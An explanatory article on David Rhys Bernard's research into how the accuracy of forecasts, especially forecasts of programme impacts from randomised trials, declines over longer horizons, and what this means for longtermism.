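# David Rhys Bernard on the accuracy of long-range forecasts

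## Bernard's question and how forecast accuracy is measured

David Rhys Bernard is an economist who studies how fast forecasts lose accuracy as they reach further into the future. This matters to anyone whose decisions have effects decades away, such as a ministry planning pensions or a charity deciding which programme to fund. It also matters for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should be a major consideration, or the main one, in our decisions today.

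Longtermists usually argue from expected value: they list the possible outcomes of an action, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the results. Since the future could hold vastly more people than the present, even a small improvement in its course can add a great deal to the total. The natural objection is that nobody can tell which actions would improve it. If an action seems about equally likely to cause a long-run benefit and an equally large long-run harm, the two cancel, leaving only its short-run effect, however large the future is. The philosopher Christian Tarsney describes roughly this worry in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*: long-run effects may be so nearly unpredictable that the expected value of our actions depends mainly on near-term considerations. The objection can hold even if we can predict some long-run effects, but only if predictability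 falls faster than the stakes rise, and one can try to measure how fast it falls.

Long before anyone tried to measure the accuracy of long-range forecasts, G. E. Moore wrote in 1903, in a passage Tarsney quotes, that no one weighing effects rationally would rely on a forecast reaching more than a few centuries ahead. Moore treated this as certain, but data that could confirm or refute it are scarce. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead, and he describes the existing literature on "long-term" forecasting, which starts at ten years, as really about the medium term. Anyone who wants to know how well we can predict the year 3000 therefore has to measure accuracy over years or decades and extrapolate. Bernard does this, and much of the disagreement about his conclusions concerns how far his results can be extrapolated.

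Bernard came to the subject from development economics. According to the Paris School of Economics' *David Rhys Bernard* page, he registered for a doctorate there in the 2018/2019 academic year, with Marc Gurgand as his supervisor, and defended his thesis, "Using experiments to evaluate non-experimental methods", on 12 September 2023. The experiments are randomised controlled trials (RCTs), in which researchers assign a treatment at random, so that the difference in outcomes between the groups measures its effect. Researchers can then compare another method's estimate with the trial's result. While a PhD candidate, Bernard gave a talk on one such method, which uses a programme's short-term effects on several "surrogate" outcomes to estimate its long-term impact.

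By the time of his defence, he had left academia for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. In its *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* (2023), he tries to turn measured forecast error into a discount on long-run value. He also wrote a chapter with the economist Eva Vivalt on the prospects of forecasting the far future for *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025).

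### State forecasts and impact forecasts

Bernard distinguished two kinds of forecast when he sought funding for one of his studies through Manifund, a website where people buy shares in charitable projects. A state forecast predicts what the world will be like at some date. An impact forecast predicts the difference an action will make, compared with not taking it.

Suppose a charity is considering giving a cash grant to every household in a district. "In five years, 30% of households will be poor" is a state forecast. "In five years, the share of poor households will be five percentage points lower with the grants than without them" is an impact forecast. To choose sensibly, the charity needs some version of the impact forecast but could do without the state forecast. This is why Bernard thinks impact forecasts matter more to people trying to improve the world.

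Someone who is good at forecasting states may not be good at forecasting impacts, and vice versa. Suppose the charity pays the grants and 20% of households are poor five years later, when 25% would have been poor without the money. The state forecast missed by ten points, but the impact forecast was exactly right, because the grants cut poverty by five points and anything else that reduced it would have done so anyway. A forecaster might also predict the 20% correctly but wrongly believe that the grants caused the whole reduction. A good record of forecasting elections or inflation is therefore only indirect evidence that someone can predict what a programme will achieve.

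Impact forecasts are also harder to check, because nobody can observe the same district both with and without the grants. In a trial, the control group shows roughly what would have happened to the treated group without the treatment. This is why Bernard, an economist interested in the far future, spends so much of his time on RCTs of deworming and cash transfers.

In the same proposal, Bernard called impact forecasting understudied, and in 2023, reporting on the finished project, he wrote that almost all previous research had dealt with state forecasts. That is less true now that DellaVigna and Vivalt have examined forecasts of treatment effects across 100 projects in *Forecasting Social Science* (2025). Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast still predicted the actual result quite well. People who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less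 accurate.

Language models can also make such predictions. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), models used researchers' preregistered plans to predict 3,068 effects from 39 papers. They did substantially better than always predicting zero or predicting the average effect found in other papers. Results like these make it hard to maintain that the effects of actions are unforeseeable in general, but they don't show how quickly forecasting skill declines for effects further into the future.

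### What counts as a long-range forecast

To study how forecast accuracy fades over time, Bernard defines a forecast's horizon as the time between the latest information it uses and the moment it predicts. In his report for Rethink Priorities, he gives the example of using outcomes from one year after a treatment to predict its effect at year ten, a horizon of nine years. Adding outcomes from year three shortens the horizon to seven years, even though the forecast is still for year ten.

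This definition lets researchers test long-range forecasts without waiting years for the outcome. If a trial began ten years ago, a researcher can show forecasters only the results from year two, ask them to predict the results in year ten, and score their answers as soon as the new survey data arrive. In his proposal on Manifund, Bernard argues that this is a real long-run forecast because the forecasters cannot know what happened inside the trial in between. They may know how the whole country fared in those years, which someone forecasting in year two would not have known, so the exercise is close to a true eight-year forecast but probably not identical.

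Bernard uses a cash transfer from the charity GiveDirectly to illustrate why one would expect forecasts to be less accurate over longer horizons. One can predict with some confidence how the transfer will affect a family's consumption and savings after a year. Predicting its effect after fifty years requires judging whether it starts a lasting rise in income, what it does for later generations, and how the wider economy responds. An error in any of these judgments carries over into the forecast.

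### Bias, noise and the scores

Trials measure their results in different units, such as dollars of income or kilograms of body weight. To make them comparable, Bernard converts each result into an effect size, which is the treatment effect divided by the standard deviation of the outcome in the control group. The standard deviation measures how widely people in that group differ on the outcome. If a grant raises annual income by $100 and the standard deviation is $500, the effect size is 0.2, which is small by a common but much-criticised rule of thumb in psychology. He also flips signs where necessary so that a positive number always means a socially beneficial effect.

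His main measure of accuracy is the mean squared error. Take each forecast *f*, subtract the outcome *y*, square the difference, and average over all *n* forecasts:

MSE = (1/*n*) × Σ(*f* − *y*)²

Squaring makes every error positive and punishes large misses more than proportionally: an error of 4 costs sixteen times as much as an error of 1. The useful property for Bernard is that the total splits exactly into two parts:

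MSE = bias² + variance

Bias is the average error, the amount by which forecasts run too high or too low as a group. Variance, which Bernard calls noise, is the average squared distance of the individual errors from that average.

A small invented case shows the split at work. A forecaster predicts inflation, in per cent, for four years.

| Year | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Squared error | Corrected forecast | Remaining error | Squared remaining error |
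|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | +3 | 9 | 4 | +2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | +2 | 4 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | | | +1 | 3.5 | | 0 | 2.5 |

The forecasts are one percentage point too high on average, so the bias and its square are both 1. Subtracting one point from every forecast brings the average error to zero and reduces the mean squared error from 3.5 to 2.5. The remaining 2.5 is noise, which no constant adjustment can reduce. Correcting for bias doesn't necessarily improve every forecast, and here it makes those for years 2 and 4 worse.

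Bernard separates bias from noise because they call for different responses. Someone who knows that a method's forecasts tend to be too high can adjust them down. Noise is a reason to trust each forecast less, and Bernard's later argument about how much weight to give long-run predictions depends on how noise grows as the forecast horizon lengthens.

Measuring the bias requires knowing the outcomes, which nobody does for effects centuries away, and Bernard accepts that any correction there would have to be more ad hoc. The subtraction also removes only the overall average error. If forecasters overrate cash grants and underrate deworming by the same amount, the average error is zero and the correction does nothing. Both mistakes stay in the total as noise, even though someone who spotted the pattern could fix them.

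Forecasting tournaments mostly ask whether an event will happen, and they usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. This is the mean squared error of the forecasts, where each forecast is a probability between 0 and 1, and each outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Bernard's example is a forecast that gives Donald Trump a 35% chance of winning the 2024 presidential election. Trump won, so that forecast scores (0.35 − 1)², or about 0.42. Had he lost, it would have scored about 0.12. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is higher than that would have done better by always answering 50%.

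The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. With natural logarithms, the 35% forecast scores about −1.05. A 1% forecast of the same event would have scored −4.6, and a 0% forecast would have scored minus infinity. The log score therefore penalises misplaced certainty far more harshly than the Brier score, whose worst possible value is 1.

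For quantities such as treatment effects, the log score is based on the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value. Suppose two people both think the most likely effect size is 0.1, but one draws a narrow bell curve around it, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the other a wide one, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true effect is 0.2, both have an absolute error (the distance between central guess and outcome) of 0.1, but the narrow curve gets a log score of about −9.5 and the wide one about +0.9, where higher is better. If the true effect is 0.11, the narrow curve wins by about 2.9 to 1.4. Bernard prefers the log score because it takes account of the full range a person considered likely. In one of his trial studies, whether experienced forecasters beat academics depends on which measure is used.

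Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events they rate at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. This is a stricter requirement than being unbiased. Suppose someone gives 70% to a hundred events, of which 60 happen, and 30% to another hundred, of which 40 happen. Their average forecast is 50% and half the events happen, so they are unbiased, but they are overconfident at both levels.

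A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. If half the events on a list happen, someone who gives each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but has not identified which events are more likely. This matters especially for long-range forecasts, because a forecaster who understands the limits of her knowledge will move her probabilities towards the base rate (how often events of that kind happen in general) the further ahead she forecasts. Her calibration can then stay perfect while her Brier score gets steadily worse.

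## What the records of forecasting platforms and tournaments show

"What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?" is Bernard and Vivalt's chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*. Greaves and colleagues, who edited the volume, include how well we can predict and control the far future among its four main groups of questions. Most of the direct evidence comes from people who scored old forecasts and compared the short-range ones with the long-range ones. In his Rethink Priorities report, Bernard cites three such analyses by other people, Dillon (2021), Niplav (2022) and Prieto (2022), mainly to discuss a flaw in this kind of comparison.

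### Platform forecasts and grant forecasts

Dillon and Niplav used data from PredictionBook and Metaculus, websites where hobbyists assign probabilities to future events and later see how accurate they were. By 2021 the PredictionBook data contained 47,548 predictions on 14,033 questions. About three-quarters were for less than a year ahead, and only 1,369 were for more than five years ahead. Those 1,369 had the best Brier scores, although one would expect them to have the worst.

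| Time until the answer | Predictions | Average Brier score | Score expected under perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

The last column shows how confident people were. Someone who always answers 90%, and is right 90% of the time, expects a Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.16 for someone who does the same at 80%. The lower figures in the bottom rows mean that forecasters gave more extreme probabilities on the long-range questions. Their confidence was about as justified as on the short-range ones, since the gap between the two scores stays between 0.022 and 0.024. The long-range questions were probably ones on which it was easy to be confident, since it's hard to believe that people can forecast five years ahead better than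 five months ahead.

The Metaculus data covered 798 yes-or-no questions and included only the community's combined forecast. Forecasts were slightly less accurate at longer range. The average Brier score worsened from 0.151 for forecasts less than a year ahead to 0.169 in the longest-range group.

On both sites, though, the further ahead people looked, the more they overestimated how often things would happen. A straight-line correction fitted to half of the PredictionBook data lowers an 80% forecast to about 74% if the answer is less than a year away, and to about 58% if it is more than five years away. The exact figures are not very reliable, because the corrected long-range forecasts were still not very well calibrated, but it is plausible that longer-range forecasts need a larger downward correction. Most questions asked whether some event would happen, and a forecaster may hesitate to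 give a low probability to a plausible-sounding event that still has years in which to happen. In Bernard's terms this is bias, so anyone using such forecasts can partly correct for it.

Prieto's forecasters worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation now called Coefficient Giving, and predicted how their own grants would turn out. Their accuracy didn't vary much with the horizon either. In a passage that Bernard quotes in the Rethink Priorities report, Prieto suggests that staff may avoid long-range forecasts about things that look especially hard to predict, but may be more willing to make short-range forecasts about them because most of the information is already available.

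### Forecasts of ten years and more

Five years is still short for anyone interested in the far future. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for collections of scored forecasts that reached ten or more years ahead. He found only a few, and all had serious faults. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. For example, one from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, so if half of someone's predictions came true, we can't tell whether they had been 50% confident in each (a good result) or 90% confident (a bad one).

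Open Philanthropy therefore commissioned a new study, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which drew 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* and two NASA reports. The researchers established what had happened for 435 of the forecasts and analysed 423. They counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. By that rule, 34% of the ten-year forecasts succeeded, as did 33% of those for 11 to 20 years and 37% of those for more than 20 years. Mullins concluded that forecasts were no more accurate over one time frame than another.

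Skill probably did decline as the horizon lengthened, but this is hard to see in the success rates because the scoring rule allowed longer forecasts a larger error. A ten-year forecast had to be right to within three years, but a 25-year forecast only to within seven and a half. Mullins puts the success rate of a random guess at 21% for forecasts of all lengths together, assuming that the event could fall anywhere in a 59-year span. On the same assumption, a random guess would be counted correct about 10% of the time at ten years and about 25% of the time at 25 years. The ten-year forecasts thus did more than three times as well as random guesses, and the longest ones perhaps one and a half times as well.

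The study's other main claim, that every forecasting method beat guessing, has even weaker support. The statistical test was based on the assumption that a method did at least as well as guessing, so finding no evidence against that assumption does not show that the method did better. Forecasts that relied on expert opinion succeeded only 17% of the time, compared with 21% for a random guess.

In a footnote to the Open Philanthropy post, Muehlhauser also objects that the study treats every forecast as a prediction of *when* something will happen. For example, somebody predicted in 1978 that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call a decent forecast for twelve years ahead. The study scored it as a failure because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. Muehlhauser advises against drawing any major conclusion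 from the results, and that seems right.

He thinks more highly of the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who asked experts precise questions about politics and economics over horizons of one to 25 years. Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* cites Tetlock's 2005 book as evidence that even well-qualified experts sometimes do little better than chance. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". The figures in Muehlhauser's Open Philanthropy post show a fairly small decline. Experts' forecasts explained about 16% of the variation in outcomes one to two years ahead, and about 13% at the longer horizons, which were mostly three to five years. The typical gap between their stated probabilities and the actual frequencies rose from about 15 percentage points to 16. Accuracy was already close to chance at the shorter horizons, so it had little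 room to decline. Few of the ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005, and none of the 25-year ones had.

Tetlock's next study, the Good Judgment Project, identified the "superforecasters", people with exceptional records on questions that mostly ran for one to six months. Open Philanthropy reproduces a chart from one of the project's unpublished reports, which measures accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance. Superforecasters did substantially better, and they were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Just before closing, both groups were almost always on the right side of 50%. Muehlhauser says the pattern is at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy falling "fairly slowly" over longer horizons. However, level accuracy over eight months is also compatible with many other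 patterns over thirty years.

### Question selection and question fixed effects

On the platforms and in Open Philanthropy's grant forecasts, long-range and short-range forecasts are largely about different questions. This flaw worries Bernard because, if people pick easier questions when they look further ahead, average accuracy can stay flat even though each question is harder to predict the further ahead it is asked.

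Two invented questions are enough to produce the effect. Suppose the error on each follows the rule

squared error = question level + slope × horizon

where the level reflects how hard the question is in itself, and the slope is 0.02 a year for both. One question asks whether a country's borders will stay the same, which is easy (level 0.02). The other asks which party will win its election, which is hard (level 0.10).

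| Question | Squared error, 1 year ahead | Squared error, 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Borders | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Election | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Now suppose people forecast the election only one year ahead and the borders only five years ahead. The error on each question still rises by 0.08 between those horizons, but an analyst sees an error of 0.12 at both and concludes that distance makes no difference.

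Forecasting questions don't come with a difficulty rating, so analysts can't adjust for difficulty directly. Dillon suggested grouping questions on similar topics. In the Rethink Priorities report, Bernard prefers to compare forecasts only with others on the same question, using question fixed effects. This method gives every question its own level and estimates one slope for all of them. The analyst subtracts the question's average from each forecast's squared error, does the same with the horizons, and fits a line through the results. The election errors and the border errors both become −0.04 and +0.04, at horizons of −2 and +2 years. This removes the difference in difficulty, and the line through these points has the correct slope of 0.02.

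The method needs several forecasts of the same question, made at different times. If a question has only one forecast, subtracting the question's averages reduces both its error and its horizon to zero, so it contributes nothing to the slope. Bernard's own trial data meet this requirement because he can predict the ten-year effect of deworming on income from two years of results and again from six. For data sets without repeated forecasts, Rethink Priorities recommends comparing forecasts within a topic or by the same forecaster. This is better than pooling all the forecasts, but selection can still distort the comparison, since one person can choose a hard question for next year and an easy one for 2040.

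Bernard credits Niplav with having already compared the accuracy of forecasts on the same question. Niplav found signs that these forecasts get less accurate as the time horizon grows, although the pooled PredictionBook data suggested the opposite. In Bernard's trial data, controlling for the question made the estimated decline in accuracy smaller, so easy long-range questions can't explain why the decline is small there.

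Question fixed effects also have a weakness on platform data. They remove differences between questions, but they don't separate the effect of a shorter forecasting horizon from the effect of the answer being almost known. On a question that closes on 31 December, forecasters may know little more in September than they did in January, and then learn the result from the news. Suppose the squared error is 0.20 at twelve, nine, six and three months before closing, and zero on the last day. A straight line fitted to those five points rises by 0.16 a year. Extended to two years ahead, it predicts an error of 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50%. The whole slope comes from the final day, since forecasts made between three months and a year ahead were equally accurate.

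Superforecasters' accuracy in the Good Judgment Project changed little between 375 and 125 days before a question closed, and was nearly perfect at the end. This late rise can distort a straight line fitted to the whole record. An analyst can reduce the problem by dropping the last weeks before a question closes or by fitting a curve instead. Bernard's trial forecasts are less affected because they reach from one to twenty years ahead and so stop well before the answer is known. For the platforms, though, a steep slope within questions would be weak evidence of how quickly accuracy fades between year five and year fifty.

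### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tournament organisers can write the questions themselves, which gives forecasters less choice of questions. The largest attempt to do this for threats to humanity is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were superforecasters and others were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the first results in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, above all about AI in the long run. The two groups then had four months and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

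By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on those questions and published the main results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and specialists did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

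AI's performance badly surprised both groups. The table shows the average probability each group assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models (competition mathematics, knowledge of many academic subjects, and understanding of long texts) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
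|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists did better on all four, but the results are hardly independent, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. The superforecasters were closer on both measures, which helps to explain how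 the two groups could end up level overall.

Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two very simple rules: assuming that nothing will change, and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favored these rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend. Long-range forecasts by humans should be compared with the same rules, but Muehlhauser found that they seldom have been.

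The most useful result for Bernard's question is that the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100. If the people who forecast 2025 well had also agreed about 2100, we could have relied on their long-run views, but the short-run scores don't help us decide which side to believe. Short-run skill may still be useful for long-run forecasting, but nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2100. Karger and colleagues report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. This may partly explain the result, because questions that resolve within three years were then unlikely to separate them from everyone else. The next batch resolves in 2030, when we will learn whether people who forecast well over three years also do so over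 eight.

### Statistical models at 10 and 25 years

Economic models can be tested over much longer periods, because countries have long kept annual statistics and a model can "forecast" from any past year. Lunsford and West (2026) tested six models this way on ten macroeconomic variables in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*. Some of the simplest models were reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead, meaning that outcomes fell inside the models' stated ranges about as often as they should.

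The model that worked depended on how the variable behaves. For variables that tend to return to an average, one good choice was an AR(1) model, which assumes that a fixed share of any gap from the average closes each year. For variables that wander without returning, one good choice was a random walk, which uses the latest value as the forecast for every future year. In a random walk, each year adds a new shock that never fades, so the variance of the forecast error is ten times its one-year value after ten years and 25 times after 25. In an AR(1) model, the effects of old shocks fade. If a fifth of the gap closes each year, the variance is about 2.7 times its one-year value after ten years and only 2.8 times after 25.

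A well-calibrated range can be too wide to be much use, so Lunsford and West have not shown that anyone can predict where an economy will be in 25 years. But their models compare well with the hobbyists on PredictionBook, whose probabilities were noticeably too high only a few years out. A random walk widens its range every year by a fixed rule, whereas people have to judge how much less they know about 2050 than about next year, and most of the people in these records had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

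## Two tests on the long-run results of randomised trials

In two studies, Bernard took forecasts based only on a trial's early results and compared them with its later results. The forecasts came from a statistical method in one study and from people in the other. Both studies dealt with impact forecasts, which forecasters on the platforms and in tournaments are rarely asked to make.

### How the surrogate index works

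The statistical method comes from medicine. Doctors who want to know whether an operation prolongs life can measure how much it shrinks the tumour, look up how tumour size relates to survival, and combine the two. This works if the operation affects survival only through tumour size. A cash grant affects a family in many ways at once, so no single short-run measure is enough. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2016) therefore combines many short-run outcomes into one prediction of the long-run outcome, called the surrogate index.

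Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, explain it with a cash transfer to the parents of eight-year-olds. The charity wants to know how the money will affect the children's chances of finishing secondary school at 18, but its trial has only surveyed them at ten. It also needs a second set of data, on other children, which records both the same measures at ten and whether they graduated. With some invented numbers, the steps are:

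1. Use the second data set to fit a model of graduation. Suppose that being enrolled in school at ten raises the predicted chance of graduating by 20 percentage points, and that each standard deviation of test score raises it by 10.
2. Apply the model to every child in the trial, in both the treatment group and the control group, to get a predicted chance of graduating.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's. If the cash raised enrolment by 10 percentage points and test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the predicted effect is 0.10 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 percentage points.

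The estimate is right only if the cash affects graduation entirely through the outcomes in the model. Suppose the cash also makes children more confident, which no survey question measures, and this raises graduation by another 3 points. The true effect is then 7 points, but the method estimates 4. The method can also overestimate the effect. If some parents use the cash to open a shop and take their teenagers out of school to work in it, and this lowers graduation by 3 points, the true effect is 1 point but the estimate is still 4.

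The 20 points for enrolment could be wrong too. Richer parents are more likely to keep a ten-year-old in school and to see the same child graduate, so a model that leaves out wealth overstates the effect of enrolment. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes a similar problem with later events. If children with good marks in the older data went on to win scholarships, the model's estimate for marks includes the effect of the scholarships. The model will then exaggerate the effect of a programme that raises marks but brings no scholarships.

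Bernard first tried the method on a Colombian programme that paid students to stay in school, with results up to twelve years after it began. In a talk, he reported that the predictions always fell within the trial's margin of error. When he removed the data on who had entered higher education by year eight, the predictions were far from the trial's results, even when the model had data on who had finished secondary school. Nearly all the accuracy had come from that one variable, which was almost the same as the outcome being predicted. The discussant at the talk added that two of the three versions of the programme had had roughly no long-run effect, which made them easy to predict. Bernard concluded that the method worked over four or five years but worked poorly at about ten.

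### Nine trials

The 2023 study repeats the test on nine trials, chosen for their long duration and large samples.

| Programme | Country | Years to last follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Deworming | Kenya | 20 |
| Payments for staying in school | Colombia | 12 |
| Empowerment of girls and incentives to delay marriage | Bangladesh | 10 |
| Cash grants | Uganda | 9 |
| School uniforms and HIV education | Kenya | 7 |
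| Help for the very poor | India | 7 |
| Psychotherapy for depressed mothers | Pakistan | 7 |
| Conditional cash transfers | Mexico | 6 |
| Cash grants to small businesses | Sri Lanka | 5 |

For each outcome, Bernard and colleagues calculated the real long-run effect. Then, without using that result, they estimated the effect from earlier surveys, with a model fitted on the trial's control group. This is easier than real forecasting, because the people in the control group lived in the same place through the same years, and their long-run outcomes were already known. Someone predicting the adult incomes of today's schoolchildren has to use data from an older generation and assume that schooling still raises incomes as much as it did then. The test therefore mainly shows how much of a programme's effect the short-run outcomes capture, and gives little evidence of how well anyone can foresee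 changes in the wider economy.

The researchers tried five ways of fitting the model, including one of their own, the M-lasso. An ordinary lasso is a regression that penalises large coefficients, so that weak predictors drop out. It keeps the short-run outcomes that best predict the long-run one, but the programme may not affect them. A child's height might predict her income well, but it wouldn't help to judge a programme that doesn't affect height. The M-lasso runs a second lasso to find the short-run outcomes that differ between the treatment and control groups, keeps every outcome that either lasso selects, and fits an ordinary regression using those outcomes.

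All five methods underestimated the long-run effects on average, whether or not the model included background characteristics such as parents' education. Without those characteristics, the M-lasso had an average bias of −0.050 standard deviations, about half the average effect of 0.105 in the trials. The bias also varied from case to case, with a standard deviation of 0.089. The mean squared error is therefore 0.050² + 0.089², or about 0.0104, and the average bias makes up only a quarter of it. Its square root, the size of a typical error, is about 0.10, roughly as large as the average effect.

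Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the estimates as a reasonable lower bound on a programme's benefits. That seems too generous, because if the biases follow a bell curve with the mean and spread above, more than a quarter of the estimates are too high.

They give two explanations for the underestimates. The first is that the surveys missed some of the ways the programmes helped, and that these mostly worked in the same direction as the ones the surveys measured. The second is that the model pulls its predictions for individuals towards the average. For the nine outcomes they examined, a difference between two people's real outcomes corresponded to a predicted difference only about 12% as large. The first explanation is better, because even a perfect model would pull its predictions towards the average, since it can't predict luck. Athey and colleagues proved that the average effect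 still comes out right if the short-run outcomes capture everything the treatment does. Plain linear regression, which has no penalty to shrink its coefficients, also had almost the same bias as the M-lasso.

The researchers also argue, on weaker evidence, that the method shrinks large effects. When they plotted the predicted effects against the real ones, the average slope was 0.3, so a real effect of 0.3 standard deviations would give a prediction of about 0.09. Noise in the trial results would flatten this line even if the method were perfect. To rule that out, they plotted the bias against the trial results and found a steep downward slope. But the second plot can't rule out noise, because the bias is the prediction minus the trial result, so a slope of 0.3 in the first plot always becomes −0.7 in the second, whatever caused it. The average bias is safer evidence, since noise in the trial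 results tends to cancel out in an average.

Surprisingly, adding background characteristics worsened the bias from −0.050 to −0.064 for the M-lasso. Leaving out family wealth had probably overstated the effect of schooling, which offset part of the underestimate. The researchers sensibly advise against relying on two errors to cancel.

Users also can't easily tell in advance whether the index will work. The model's accuracy in predicting people's outcomes had no clear relation to its accuracy in predicting the programme's effect. The index seemed more accurate for simple programmes (average absolute error 0.059) than for complex ones (0.107), but with only 16 treatments the difference could be due to chance.

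The study's result on the forecast horizon is also inconclusive. The researchers compared predictions of the same outcome from earlier and later surveys, and estimated that the absolute bias grew by 0.006 standard deviations a year, with a standard error of 0.005. This estimate is compatible with no growth, but also with growth of about 0.016 a year, which over ten years would add an error larger than the average programme's effect.

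The method is biased, but its estimates are more precise. Its standard errors, which measure how much an estimate would vary by chance if one repeated the study, were on average 52% as large as those from the long-run trial results. A trial would need almost four times as many participants to reduce its standard errors by that much. The index is more precise because it leaves out the effects of events unrelated to the short-run outcomes, such as an illness at thirty.

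Bernard and colleagues suggest that some researchers might therefore prefer the index even when they have the long-run data. On their own averages, the index would rarely be more accurate. If *s* is the standard error of the trial result, the expected squared error is *s*² for the trial and about 0.0104 + (0.52*s*)² for the index, so the index is more accurate only if *s* is above roughly 0.12. A trial that assigns individuals to two equal groups gets below that with about 280 people, and the Colombian trial had more than 13,000, so the index is mainly useful for people who can't wait for the long-run results.

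### Human forecasts of seven trials

A statistical model is limited to the data in the surveys. People can also think about what a grant does to a family over ten years, so they might account for some of the channels that the index misses. To test this, *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024) collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people, about 51 each, of the short-run and long-run effects of seven trials. All seven had results from at least five years after treatment.

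Three groups made forecasts. Academics came through the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts of their results, and lay people came through Prolific, which recruits paid survey participants. The third group had good records on forecasting sites such as Metaculus. Bernard raised the money for this group through a Manifund proposal, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, which offered them $50 an hour for about two hours' work.

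Academics and experienced forecasters were both more accurate than lay people on every measure. The experienced forecasters also beat the academics on the log score, but there was no significant difference in absolute error. Bernard concludes that the forecasters were better at giving a range but no better at picking the most likely effect within it. All three groups were overconfident, the experienced forecasters least so. Asking experienced forecasters instead of academics would have done little to improve a charity's best estimate of a programme's effect, but it would have helped somewhat in judging how wrong that estimate might be.

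This comparison is based on few forecasters. Bernard had given himself a 75% chance of recruiting 30 if he got the funding, but he fell short. He spent $1,100 of the $3,000 he received, enough for eleven people at the planned $100 each. He later told Manifund that he had been significantly overconfident and had underestimated how busy good forecasters are, and he recommended paying at least $100 an hour. The differences were still statistically significant. But collecting many forecasts from each person tells us more about those people than about experienced forecasters in general, and the ones who accepted $50 an hour may not be typical.

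Averaging people's forecasts improved accuracy, as it did in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but neither the academics nor the experienced forecasters consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. The researchers also gave randomly chosen participants extra information about good forecasting practice, the programme or the place where it ran, and found no evidence that any of it improved accuracy. They could have missed a small benefit, but these are the obvious things to put in a briefing, so the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to fix long-range forecasts with a better one.

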